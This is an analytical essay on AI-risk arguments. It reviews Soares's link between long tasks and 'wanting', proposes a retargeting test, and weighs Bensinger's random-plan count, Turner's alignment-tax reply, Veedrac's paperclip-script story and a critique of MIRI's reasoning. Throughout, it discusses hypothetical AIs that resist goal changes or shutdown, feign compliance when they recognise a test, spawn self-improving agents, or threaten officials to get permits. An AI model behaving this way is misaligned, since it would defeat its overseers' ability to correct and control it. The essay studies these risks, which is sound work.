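With Soares's meaning, the first line is true by definition, but the second becomes doubtful, because a system might bring about whatever result people ask for without any tendency to interfere with their tests.

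Christiano describes a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would get the most X?" Someone who follows its answers will get a lot of X, even when things go wrong. But the same system may answer equally well when asked about Y. Its skill would then be working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and people could control what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Christiano argues that the case for AI risk depends heavily on people being unable to control an AI's wants or test for them.

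This comparison suggests a procedure, which we can call the retargeting test:

1. Decide what to test: a model on its own, or a larger program that contains it.
2. Give it a target X, put obstacles in the way, and check that it still achieves X.
3. Change the target to Y by whatever means its operators normally have, such as a new prompt.
4. See whether it now pursues Y just as well, or goes on steering towards X or towards something else.
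5. Make the change again halfway through a task, when it means giving up X, and see whether the system tries to prevent it.

The last step goes beyond Christiano's example by testing Soares's prediction that a system with the wrong target will treat people who try to stop it as obstacles. A system that passes every step may be extremely competent, but people decide what it is competent at, while a system that fails has a target its operators do not control.

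One commenter in the thread predicted with 70% confidence that by December 2025 AIs would write novels good enough to beat a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. The commenter also expected that such AIs could still be about as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Someone else pointed out that the commenter had defined everything in the prediction except "tool-like", which was what people disagreed about. The retargeting test would have helped here because it gives the word at least some content.

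### A chess program

Soares grants that a strong chess program shows a type of want-like behaviour, since it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves. But a programmer can make it play to lose by reversing the sign of its score, and the program will do nothing to defend its previous target.

One commenter observed that the program will not stop you if you flip over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves for it. The commenter then posed a dilemma for Soares. If the program wants to win, knowing that a system wants something does not help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If the program does not want to win, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

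In the post, Soares treats the gap between chess programs and more worrying systems as a matter of degree. That cannot be the whole answer, because a program could become much better at chess without taking account of a person reaching to unplug it. To do that, it would need a wider view of the situation, which is the point Müller and Cannon made about frames. So the first line of the argument begins to matter only when the obstacles include people as well as those on the board.

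### A question-answering system

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI how to reduce malaria, receives a good plan, and then asks how to reduce measles. The second request tests whether the AI has its own goal of reducing malaria. If it does, it might slip mosquito control into the measles plan, but if it only works out the consequences of actions, it will leave malaria out.

A participant in the thread quoted an earlier comment in which Soares addressed systems like this. He argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan for a hard task in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise. Even chess is too complicated for that. A question-answering system given a hard enough problem may therefore find no plan, or run out of memory and time. Otherwise, it has to recommend running a reasoner that responds to events as they happen,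 or ask people to keep reporting events to it and following its next instruction. Someone must then make sure that the reasoner or the question-answering system has the right goals.

A critic replied that people could ask the question afresh at each stage. It is hard to see why asking many times would give a system a desire for the final outcome if asking once did not. The critic imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person review an hour of its work at a time and rate how well each action seemed to serve the project. An AI trained this way would be more likely to want to take actions the reviewer approves of than to want a particular result in six months. The critic suggested that companies achieve long-run results in a similar way. When someone objected that employees do want things, such as to satisfy their bosses, the critic agreed but said that the danger depends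 greatly on how far into the future those wants extend.

This is a good reply to Soares's comment, which shows that something has to keep responding to events throughout a long project, but not that any part of the system must care how the project ends. But the critic admitted that hour-by-hour approval might not lead to the best way of completing the project, and that nobody knew how much worse the system would perform. If it performs much worse, companies will be tempted to train on final results instead.

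Another commenter had a different concern. An AI that could design a fusion power plant would have to foresee obstacles and revise its plans internally, much as an agent does, even if it only ever produced text. Whether it counts as wanting something in Soares's sense would then depend partly on what people had connected it to, and less on how it thinks. The retargeting test has the same weakness, since it also looks only at behaviour.

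### A language model inside an agent program

Developers can turn a language model into an agent by placing it inside a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result. Christiano said that such agents already reorient towards a target when they meet obstacles, and that nobody disputes this. A model that can describe how to achieve X in the present situation will naturally take the obstacles into account.

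Another critic argued that this kind of wanting need not be alarming. People wrote the prompts and surrounding program for the agents of that time, and understood how they worked. They could also read an agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. An operator who wanted the agent to pursue Y instead of X could edit the instructions, so the agent would pass the retargeting test for a reason people understood.

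The critic added that this reassurance would be lost if most of an agent's power came from large amounts of reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from the program engineers had written around the model. This discussion took place in the months after Soares's 2023 post, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning to train agents, so the critic's description of those early agents is weak evidence about today's agents.

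The result can also depend on whether we test the language model alone or the whole agent. One participant, who was trying to put the defenders' case, suggested that the agent might have worrying wants even if the model had none. Agents are more useful when they overcome more obstacles, so developers have reason to keep giving them more responsibility for doing so. This could eventually produce a system with dangerous power to shape the world, even though nobody had ever trained a neural network with goals about the world. The participant doubted that this would happen, but the distinction is sound, and we still have to test the whole agent if the model passes. For example, an operator might change the goal in the opening instructions and find that the agent was still working from notes and subtasks it had written for the old one.

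### Wanting something and wanting the wrong thing

A defender of Soares accepted much of what the critics said. An AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want, in a way people can see and control, "would be super safe", the defender wrote, but it would still want things. The title of Soares's post does not mention hidden or uncontrollable wanting. The defender proposed first establishing that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, then arguing about whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want.

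When a commenter remarked that he could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out, someone else in the thread replied that the original issue was whether a system could do such things without wanting anything at all. Soares agrees that a system can do X without wanting X, and his second claim depends on it. The person replying added that an AI able to answer very hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. This last claim goes well beyond the behaviourist definition and is another prediction about how training turns out.

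Soares does not equivocate if we keep his steps apart, because he makes the claim about unintended targets before he warns that an AI will treat its operators as obstacles. But Christiano's charge does succeed against the three-line argument above, and against anyone who reads Soares's post as proof that competent AI will resist control. Readers could easily take it that way, because Soares says that an AI succeeding at long tasks without more wants would be "a contradiction" or at least an extreme surprise, and the word "wants" makes this sound like a claim about the AI's loyalties.

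By the end of the thread, the two sides' positions were close. A critic said it would be better to tell people that language-model agents already want things, that they will become more competent, and that this would be increasingly scary if what they wanted conflicted with what humans want. The defender replied that this was almost exactly the pitch he had been giving. He also thought that he and Soares agreed about what would make the situation hopeful: AIs whose visible reasoning continued to reflect their thinking faithfully up to human level and beyond. They still disagreed about whether future AIs would be like that.

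### The premise about control

To get from wanting to danger, a defender therefore has to add something like this:

> People will not be able to choose what the system wants, or to detect and correct a mistake in time.

The retargeting test can count against this premise, but a good result is not conclusive. In situations that training covers, an AI that wants X may behave just like one that wants something that usually accompanies X. The test adds situations outside training, but only ones people can arrange, and nobody can safely arrange one in which a powerful AI really could take over. An AI that recognised the test might also accept each new target because resisting would reveal that it wants something else. This is why Christiano mentioned testing as well as control.

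The premise about control also differs from the premise that the system has harmful goals. Suppose officers seize the ministry and order the benign malaria system to withhold medicine from their opponents. If it refuses and prevents them from changing its instructions, it fails the retargeting test, and most people would be glad. An obedient system would pass the test and withhold the medicine. When the system itself is the danger, its goals are harmful and people cannot correct them.

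## Whether plans for hard goals are dangerous whoever makes them

A defender of these arguments could avoid the dispute over goals and control by showing that almost any plan for a hard result is dangerous. The planner's goals would then hardly matter, because carrying out a plan that worked would endanger everyone whether the planner was a kind AI, a cruel AI or a committee of people.

In 2023, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued for something close to the view that plans for hard goals are dangerous whoever makes them. Alex Turner replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that nobody can predict harm from an AI without assuming something about how it chooses among plans, and that Bensinger's argument implicitly makes such an assumption.

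### Bensinger's random plan

Bensinger asks us to imagine drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast-running whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation that works as a human brain does, but faster. He says that pressing a button to execute the plan would kill all humans "with very high probability".

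Bensinger argues that whole-brain emulation is so hard that achieving it usually requires enough new knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. He adds that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats. As in MIRI's later argument, the resources include what people need to live, and the threats include people. Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself", though he allows that a small minority of successful plans would be safe. He thinks this seems odd to us only because nearly all the impressive plans we have seen came from humans, who have a lot in common.

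If he is right, it won't help much to build an AI that recommends plans and leaves people to carry them out, because a lethal plan kills people whoever executes it. This part of the argument is sound, and it does not depend on how many plans are lethal.

Some readers did not see why lethal plans should dominate the draw, since extra steps make a plan longer and the draw favours short plans. Suppose each additional bit of length halves a plan's weight, and describing how to seize the power stations takes three bits. The longer plan then comes up more often among the successes only if seizing the power stations makes success more than eight times as likely. If the ordinary plan already works half the time, the extra step can at most double its chance of success. But if the ordinary plan has a one-in-a-million chance, the extra step could make success up to a million times as likely, which would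 offset about 20 bits of added length. Bensinger's argument therefore depends heavily on the goal being hard.

Another reader accepted the claim for a different reason. This reader thought the shortest successful plans would mostly consist of running some strange program and following its instructions, and that the program would turn out to be an extremely intelligent AI. The reader called the argument mostly circular. Bensinger replied that it merely had an extra step, which seems right, since we have no reason to expect a program drawn at random to care about people. But in that case the plan is lethal because of the goals of the AI it creates, so the argument still depends on the premise about harmful goals.

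### Asking an oracle to cure cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents an earlier version of the idea in a lightly fictionalised conversation between Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says most of the promising ones rely on acquiring resources and on "consequentialism", which here means choosing whatever actions will bring about the desired result. He adds that most of them acquire resources in ways that are bad for people. His explanation is that consequentialism takes far fewer bits to specify than human values do.

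Wentworth then supposes that somebody asks for a cure from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A careful researcher might request 100 plans and throw away the unfriendly ones. Raemon replies that the researcher may be unable to tell which are unfriendly, and might have to read an enormous number of plans before finding a good one. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-looking plans may not help either, since some plans could look reasonable and still be harmful.

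The conversation grew out of a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and Ngo responded by replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because chess programs exist and have not killed anyone. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. So something other than the argument's structure must show whether it holds for curing cancer.

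One commenter proposed that a task is safe if it is easy or cut off from the real world. Proving a theorem is hard but isolated, whereas starting a large company is hard and involves dealing with people everywhere. Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter said that once a task is hard enough, any AI able to do it could also think of strategies that involve betraying its makers. An AI that can outwit business competitors, for example, is not far from realising that it could outwit people in general. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the AI would choose such a strategy.

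Several commenters also objected to the chess example. They said a chess program is safe because it searches only through chess moves, whereas a powerful general AI told to win might drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed about the general AI, but he was asking how agent-like the *first* AI able to do a task would have to be. An AI that is both highly intelligent and highly agent-like will probably do undesirable things when given almost any task, so we can learn little about curing cancer in particular from its behaviour. The objection supports Ngo's point, because if one system wins at chess harmlessly and another wins by drugging people, the danger cannot come from the task of winning at chess.

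A further comment pointed out that, even for the same disease, what the AI can output affects whether dangerous solutions are much longer than safe ones. Suppose it can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into a patient. A mixture of tiny robots that took over society, did the necessary research and then cured the patient would technically count as a solution, but it would need a huge number of coordinated parts, so its description would be far longer than an ordinary drug's. Now suppose the AI can only propose a program to run on a server. The program has to gain some power over the world before it can treat anybody, and going on to gain much more is a smaller step.

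Ordinary drug discovery requires more than a mixture, though, because somebody also has to run trials, deal with unexpected results and manufacture the drug. In the same thread, Soares repeated his point that a plan for dealing with surprises usually has to include something that reasons as it goes. He was not sure that curing cancer was complicated enough for this to apply, since an absurd amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

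### Veedrac's paperclip script

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story about an AI with no goals of its own, a very capable text predictor that keeps no memory between outputs and can manage only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

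In the story's main line, the owner sensibly does not run the program. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed or ordered an annoying number of paperclips. Or one of the many copies of the model might have written code to fix the poor coordination among them. Later copies could have improved on that code until a large, self-improving collection of programs was pursuing paperclips in ways that harmed everyone.

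The model produced the program because it was good at finding effective answers and setting up an agent is an effective way to get things done, not because anything in the model wanted this. Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean roughly how close something comes to the best possible answer. The danger is that being extremely good at general tasks "makes dangerous things accessible", and an agent is only the means by which the harm happens.

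The story makes one persuasive point, that confirming a model has no hidden motives does not make every answer it gives safe to act on, especially once developers have put it inside an agent program.

But the story still depends on what the goal is. The owner asked for "lots of" paperclips, while the model's program has the goal of getting "the most" paperclips. The owner would be content with a few boxes, but the program's goal always gives it a reason to continue. A different model could have interpreted "a better way" as one that was cheaper, quicker, or no more trouble than the first suggestion. The danger in the story comes from the model's interpretation of "better" and the absence of any limit on what the program may do.

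One reader also objected that Veedrac pictured a planner finishing its work before an agent began to act, when in reality one has to think while carrying out a plan. Veedrac answered that the model in the story does produce its steps one at a time, and that being able to suggest a good next action is different from being an agent that takes it. The reader also felt that the post was more of a story than an argument, which is fair, since it describes one way for things to go wrong without estimating how likely it is.

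Another reader pointed out that most highly optimised results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, for example, might require dangerous equipment, but the result is a number on paper. Veedrac replied that a number is harmless because there is so little room for it to be anything else, but that extreme results are generally dangerous in a wide enough domain. A baseball optimised far enough for speed, for instance, would end the world. The reader then argued in support that human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, and that pushing any one thing to an extreme is likely to disturb some of the others.

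That is a good reason to fear extreme optimisation of a single quantity, but it does not show that every hard goal requires such optimisation. The benign system's malaria programme must reduce the number of parasites to zero, but it doesn't have to do so with the greatest possible speed or certainty. How much further a system optimises once its plan is good enough depends on the system rather than the goal.

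### Turner's reply

Turner separates two claims that people often treat as one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* give an AI reason to do similar things, such as seeking power. What he calls success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger describes his own argument as instrumental convergence holding for plans, but Turner says it is success-conditioned convergence.

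Turner then argues that both claims depend on the AI's psychology. He uses the word for anything that affects how the AI works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. One reader found the word too suggestive of human minds, and another said that Turner meant a probability distribution over the ways an AI might behave. Turner accepted that the word had flaws but kept it. His argument works just as well if we read "psychology" as "whatever determines which plan the AI picks".

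Turner grants that the world limits what any planner can do. He imagines himself in a hallway with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, each behind a door that opens only one way. He has only a few minutes, so no plan will get him both fruits. But the hallway does not determine whether he goes to the apples or the bananas, or stays in the hallway.

To predict an AI's behaviour, we likewise need a function that takes the set of possible plans and picks one. Turner says that people who locate the danger in the task are tacitly assuming this function:

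> *f*(Plans) = the plan with the highest probability of success

Such an AI will choose a dangerous plan whenever that plan is even slightly more likely to work than the best safe one. Turner compares it with an AI that uses the same rule but considers only safe plans, assuming for the sake of argument that it can identify them correctly. The second AI may succeed less often, and the difference between the two probabilities of success is the alignment tax. If the best plan of any kind works 95% of the time and the best safe plan works 90% of the time, the tax is five percentage points.

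The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the AI pays it depends on the AI. Turner considers three cases:

- **No safe plan exists.** The danger then really is in the task, whatever the AI is like. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever. He does not think that Bensinger believes ordinary hard goals are like this.
- **Safe plans are as easy to find as dangerous ones.** The tax is zero, and any danger comes entirely from how the AI chooses.
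- **Safe plans exist but cost something.** The world sets the price, and the AI's psychology determines whether it will give up some chance of success for safety, whether it is willing to lie, and which plans it thinks of at all.

Whole-brain emulation and curing cancer presumably belong in the last case. Someone might reply that companies will prefer AIs that refuse to accept the tax, since those AIs succeed more often. Turner notes that this argument is about economic competition, and that it also depends on a prediction of how the resulting AIs will choose.

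Bensinger draws at random from the successful plans, favouring short ones, rather than assuming that the AI picks the plan most likely to succeed. Turner answers that this is also an assumption about how AIs choose, because a claim about "most" plans has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much weight each plan gets. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue had made the same point about infinite sets of plans. An AI with a strong aversion to lying would choose different plans from one that hated people, so each would need its own weights.

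### An example with eight plans

Suppose exactly eight plans would rid a country of malaria. Four are unsafe and take 20 bits to write down. The other four are safe and take 30 bits, because they include 10 bits of instructions about leaving people alive and in charge. Real plans would be much longer, but the arithmetic would work the same way.

Half of the plans are unsafe. But Bensinger's draw favours short plans, so we give a plan of *n* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The unsafe plans have a total weight of 4 × 2<sup>−20</sup>, and the safe ones 4 × 2<sup>−30</sup>. The unsafe total is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the safe total, so the chance of drawing an unsafe plan is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

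A filter that lets every safe plan through but misses 1% of the unsafe ones would cut the unsafe plans' weight from 1,024 times that of the safe plans to 10.24 times. The chance that a plan which gets through is unsafe would still be 10.24/11.24, or about 91%. If the filter missed only 1 in 100,000 unsafe plans, that chance would fall to about 1%.

| How the plan is chosen | Chance that it is unsafe |
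|---|---|
| All eight plans equally likely | 50% |
| Short plans favoured | 99.9% |
| Short plans favoured, filter misses 1% | 91% |
| Short plans favoured, filter misses 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Bensinger is right that safe plans can be as numerous as unsafe ones and still almost never turn up. The safe plans here are 30 bits long and the unsafe ones 20, which makes each safe plan about a thousand times less likely. He is also right to distrust a check that sounds strict. If a laboratory caught 99% of unsafe plans, about nine in ten of the plans it approved would still be unsafe.

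The example also supports Turner, because every row contains the same eight plans. The world and the task stay the same, and the figure goes from 50% to 99.9% and down to 1% only because the plan is selected differently. The two ways of choosing by success alone can also give different results. Suppose the safe plans worked 95% of the time and the unsafe ones 90%. An AI that picked the plan most likely to succeed would choose a safe one, but a plan drawn at random from the successful ones would still be unsafe about 99.9% of the time.

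The figure of ten bits is also arbitrary. Wentworth expects a gap because he thinks human values are complicated, so a plan that respects them must be long. But some plans, such as one for an ordinary malaria drug, can leave people unharmed without containing a description of their values. If safe plans were ten bits shorter than dangerous ones, as they might be for a mixture to inject into a patient, the same weights would make 99.9% of the draws safe.

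### Finding rare good plans

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that it mattered whether 1% of plans were good or only one in ten billion. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and about 33 in the second, and he did not consider that a difference in kind. He said that if people can tell good plans from bad, developers can train a neural network to imitate their judgements and then use reinforcement learning to search for plans the network rates highly.

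Oliver Habryka, another commenter, replied that people would never get started. If it takes ten hours to think through a plan's consequences, and one plan in a hundred million is good, somebody would have to spend more than 100,000 years checking plans to find the first one to approve.

Steinhardt answered that people can compare bad plans with one another. Researchers had taught an AI to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, so the AI could improve long before it succeeded. People could also point to the part of a plan they objected to. He thought the number of bits needed was much higher than 33, probably between 1,000 and 100,000, but he saw no reason why a method that could supply 100 bits would stop working beyond that. Habryka pointed to problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, such as reversing a hash function, which cryptographers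 design to be easy to compute and very hard to undo. In a reply that also appears in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, Steinhardt limited his claim to most problems that come up in machine learning. Habryka was not sure that finding safe plans was one of those.

Someone else in the thread pointed out that checks make mistakes. If there are 10<sup>50</sup> bad plans for every good one and a check misses one bad plan in a million, 10<sup>44</sup> bad plans will get through for each good one. The reply was that people can check twice and combine different sources of information. That would work well if the mistakes were independent. In the example with eight plans, two independent filters that each missed 1% of unsafe plans would together miss 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an unsafe plan would fall from 91% to about 9%. But if the second filter missed exactly the same plans as the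 first, the chance would stay at 91%. Two reviewers who rely on the same theory of how a drug works could easily miss the same problems.

Steinhardt's own estimate suggests that a check at the end can supply only a small part of the information needed to find a safe plan. A check that misses one unsafe plan in a million supplies about 20 bits. If finding a safe plan takes 1,000 bits, nearly all of the remaining 980 or so must come from the way the AI generates plans. Steinhardt proposes to change how the AI generates plans by training it on people's judgements, which will fail if the AI learns to produce plans that merely look good to them. Whether the training succeeds or fails is a question about what Turner calls psychology.

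### When counting plans is enough

Turner leaves room for a weaker conjecture that optimising hard for success tends to produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are dangerous. Bensinger's count would then be relevant as part of an explanation of how AIs come to choose their plans.

Immediately after his argument about plans, Bensinger says he expects the systems that machine learning produces to resemble randomly drawn plans, in the respects that matter, more than plans devised by a civilisation of brilliant humans. His argument needs this premise, which is about AI rather than about plans. He admits that neither kind of plan is a particularly good description of real AI systems. A critic objected that one can describe any training process as weighted random sampling, so calling it random establishes nothing until someone specifies the weights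 and how they differ from those of a human learner.

One reader of Turner's post still thought he had answered too quickly, and offered a comparison with gas. Two equal containers are joined by an open sliding door. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the gas particles have more than 55% of them on one side, so you will not trap that many by closing the door. In principle, you could do it with a device that tracked every particle and opened and shut the door at the right moments. But nobody closing the door by hand is doing anything like that, so counting arrangements is a good explanation of why you will fail. The reader thought that counting plans might similarly explain why a real AI's plan would kill people, but took no firm position on whether it does. If it does, pointing out that an AI *could* favour safe plans is a weak reply.

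Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the plans rather than how people or AIs select them, and that how much the selection matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. The reader agreed that selection would be at fault, but said this left open whether AI is like the gas.

Counting works for the gas because the person closing the door ignores where the particles are. AI developers give some consideration to whether plans are safe. They train models to refuse certain requests, test them and withdraw some that behave badly. If those efforts barely affect which plans an AI considers, developers are like the person closing the door by hand, and Bensinger's count is a reasonable guide to what will happen. If the efforts strongly shape the AI's choices, developers are closer to having the device, and even a correct count could be almost useless for predicting which plans their AI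 will choose.

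## Whether facts about goal-pursuers in general apply to a particular system

Claims about agents in general raise much the same difficulty as Bensinger's count of plans. Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI each describe what systems with goals tend to do. Anyone who applies such a description to a particular system needs some reason to think it is not an exception.

In August 2025, the LessWrong post *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argued that MIRI had given no reason to think that facts about goal-pursuers in general apply to a particular system. The post replies to the essay *The Problem*, which MIRI credits mainly to Bensinger.

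It opens with a joke about meeting a stranger and wondering how many children they have. The answer is a whole number, zero or more, that fits in 32 binary digits, a size computers often use to store numbers. More than 99.9% of such numbers are above one million, so by this reasoning the stranger probably has more than a million children.

The mistake is to replace "this is a count of somebody's children" with "this is a 32-bit number". The critic calls this diagnostic dilution, which means replacing specific information with something vaguer that it implies, then drawing a conclusion that only the vaguer information supports. One reader objected that the joke works only if every 32-bit number is equally likely. Another suggested more realistic weights that make small numbers far more common. By that reader's rough formula, the chance of a number above a million is around 5%, which is still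 absurdly high for a count of children.

Leaving out detail is often harmless, but it can lead to a false conclusion. If Bob is a practising doctor, he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic. The same inference would be wrong if Bob were a vet, even though vets can also prescribe medicines.

### The stadium builder

The critic's version of MIRI's argument concerns an AI that builds football stadiums:

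1. An AI builds football stadiums autonomously.
2. It will show many goal-directed behaviours.
3. Systems that pursue goals often seek to eliminate agents that threaten them.
4. So the stadium builder is likely to seek to eliminate agents that threaten it.

We accept line 2 because we can imagine the work of building a stadium. The AI has to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with everyone who has a say in planning permission, and spend its budget on finishing the stadium rather than on a statue outside. But imagining this work in more detail doesn't show that the AI has to eliminate anyone. Line 3 therefore rests on a thesis about agents in general, and line 4 follows only if we ignore the fact that this agent is a stadium builder.

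The critic admits that this is a caricature, and a reader complained that the post does not quote the argument it attacks. But some of MIRI's sentences do fit the caricature. MIRI writes that an AI needs no survival instinct to resist being shut down, because "it suffices that the AI be highly capable and goal-oriented at all". Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that a superintelligence, whatever its goals, would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. That is doubtful for an AI whose goal is to give a football club the stadium it wants, because the club would have to make many of the relevant decisions.

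MIRI is more careful when it argues that ASI would wipe us out, because it limits its claims to ASIs that developers have failed to align, a narrower class than goal-pursuers in general. A defender who relies on that passage still has to show that a given system belongs to this class.

### When the wider class is enough

We can state the objection in terms of probability. Let Y mean that a system pursues goals, X that it is a specific kind of goal-pursuer, such as a stadium builder, and A that it behaves dangerously. P(A|Y) is the probability that a system behaves dangerously given that it pursues goals. If we know that a system is an X, we need P(A|X) instead, and a high P(A|Y) does not guarantee that P(A|X) is high.

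One commenter doubted that this was a fallacy at all, on the grounds that two sufficiently strong steps, from X to Y and from Y to A, ought to add up to a strong one. Another commenter worked out when they do. By the definition of conditional probability,

> P(not A|X) = P(not A and X) / P(X)

and, since every X is a Y,

> P(X|Y) = P(X) / P(Y).

Multiplying these together cancels P(X):

> P(not A|X) × P(X|Y) = P(not A and X) / P(Y).

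Every harmless X is also a harmless Y, so the right-hand side cannot be larger than P(not A and Y) / P(Y), which is P(not A|Y). Dividing by P(not A|X) gives the bound:

> P(X|Y) ≤ P(not A|Y) / P(not A|X).

A specific kind of system can be much safer than the wider class only if it makes up a small part of that class. The commenter gave the example of a call to the veterinary department about a tiger in the garden. If the department passes this on as "a feline", the staff who come will be surprised to find a tiger, but only because tigers are a tiny fraction of the felines they deal with.

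Suppose P(A|Y) is 0.99, and 100 of 10,000 goal-pursuing systems are harmless. If half of the systems are of the kind we care about, at most 100 of those 5,000 can be harmless, so P(A|X) is at least 0.98. If only 50 are of that kind, anywhere from none to all of them could be harmless, so P(A|X) could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Systems of the specific kind, out of 10,000 | Share of the wider class | Lowest possible chance that one is dangerous |
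|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0% |

The commenter thought that AI belongs near the top of this table, because systems that do long, complex tasks are the standard example of systems that pursue goals. The critic replied that most dangerous agents might succeed at long tasks even if most systems that succeed at long tasks aren't dangerous. That is true in general, just as most professional basketball players are tall but few tall people play professionally. But it doesn't answer the commenter, who also assumed that nearly all goal-pursuers are dangerous. Given that assumption and a large share, the commenter's conclusion follows.

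The critic's better answer is that the two probabilities come from different thought experiments. In one, we think of useful jobs for an advanced AI and imagine systems such as the stadium builder. In the other, we think of agents with all sorts of possible goals and arrive at the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that is typical in the first may be very rare in the second.

In the bound, P(A|Y) and P(X|Y) must refer to the same collection of systems. If the collection contains agents with every possible goal, it may be reasonable to say that 99% of them are dangerous. But the AIs that companies train, test and sell could easily make up less than 1% of that collection, and then the bound would place no limit on how safe they are. If the collection contains only AIs that companies are likely to build, the bound does limit how safe they can be, but the 99% figure needs evidence about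 those AIs in particular.

The kinds of goals a system has also affect how dangerous it is. In a discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, one participant observed that people take up and drop many goals without trying to preserve them, much as an apple-pie business opens while pies are profitable and closes when they are not. Someone else answered that the business serves its owner's more lasting goals, such as money and status. The first participant wondered whether those might be temporary too, but agreed that even a temporary goal would make a system resist interference while the goal lasted. So humans, the goal-pursuers we know best, only partly resemble the agents in Bostrom's thesis.

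None of this shows that the stadium builder is safe. At a share of 0.5%, the bound allows P(A|X) to be 1 as well as 0. If we knew only that a system pursued goals, the wider class would be a sensible place to start. The critic's complaint is strong only to the extent that we know more than that.

### What we know about the stadium builder

In another reply, about how much we do know, a commenter accused the critic of imagining an ideal AI that just builds stadiums, when developers actually draw a random AI from those that look, in training, as if they just build stadiums. Some AIs that behave well in training will behave differently afterwards.

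This reply changes X. We may use everything we know about a system, but if we know only that it built simulated stadiums without hurting anyone, then X is "it behaved like a harmless stadium builder in training". The critic answered that the post did not assume this problem away, because the unwanted appearance of power-seeking goals is a key premise of the theory that predicts it. That is fair, but it also means the critic cannot treat a clean training record as settling the matter.

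Several commenters wanted a different task. One suggested that the AI might run a stadium, keeping it clean and maximising its income, instead of building one and stopping. Taking over the world economy would then start to look attractive. For instance, the AI could make tickets the standard currency, or replace the fans with robots that attend obsessively. The commenter claimed more generally that different goals call for increasingly similar means as their time horizon grows, and later suggested that any task without an end point is a problem unless it is to keep humans alive and well.

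The critic replied that these are goals, whereas a task is something we suppose the AI has done, without assuming whether or how it wanted to do it. This distinction is sound, because a company could run a stadium profitably for 50 years without trying to make as much money as is physically possible. The commenter's example has the AI maximise the stadium's income, which specifies what the AI is aiming for as well as what it achieves. The conclusion that the AI is dangerous therefore rests partly on a premise about the content of its goals.

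The same commenter pointed out that the post skips MIRI's section on wrong goals. Suppose developers tried to make an AI build stadiums legally but accidentally gave it the goal of building them legally or not. The AI might threaten the mayor to get a permit, or hire gangs to harass people living on the site, if it could get away with it.

The critic found this frustrating because the post never assumes that the AI has the goal of building stadiums, only that it builds them. MIRI likewise assumes that ASI will complete long tasks. We can't infer from what an AI does that we can reason about it as a typical goal-driven agent, and this problem arises before the question of which goal it has. The critic argued that until someone justifies that inference, MIRI has not shown why it matters that the right goals are hard to instil.

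This answer works against the four-line argument. If "goal-directed" means only that the AI copes with suppliers and planning officers, we cannot infer that a slight error in its goal would set it against everybody who might interfere. But the mayor example concerns one particular system with one particular flaw, rather than agents in general. Imagining such a system is the critic's own method, and we can see directly why it might threaten the mayor. The critic showed that building a stadium does not require removing threats, but a particular builder might still remove them. To say how likely that is, we need to know something about its goals, so a full assessment of MIRI's case must include the section on wrong goals.

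### AI that must succeed under attack

One way the critic considers repairing the inference is to change the task, so that the AI has to build stadiums while opponents attack it with hacking, weapons or lawsuits. An AI that succeeded in those conditions would presumably have to eliminate threats in some sense. The critic thinks this worry is legitimate, since many people talk about using AI to secure geopolitical dominance, but not central to MIRI's case. Another reader guessed that the missing step was competition, in which AIs that can defend against some source of failure displace those that cannot.

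Even an ordinary builder has some opponents. One commenter listed squatters, dishonest contractors and malicious regulators. The commenter thought developers might be able to specify which of these a stadium builder should deal with and how, but would find this much harder for a task like liberating the people of North Korea. The critic agreed that such tasks are riskier.

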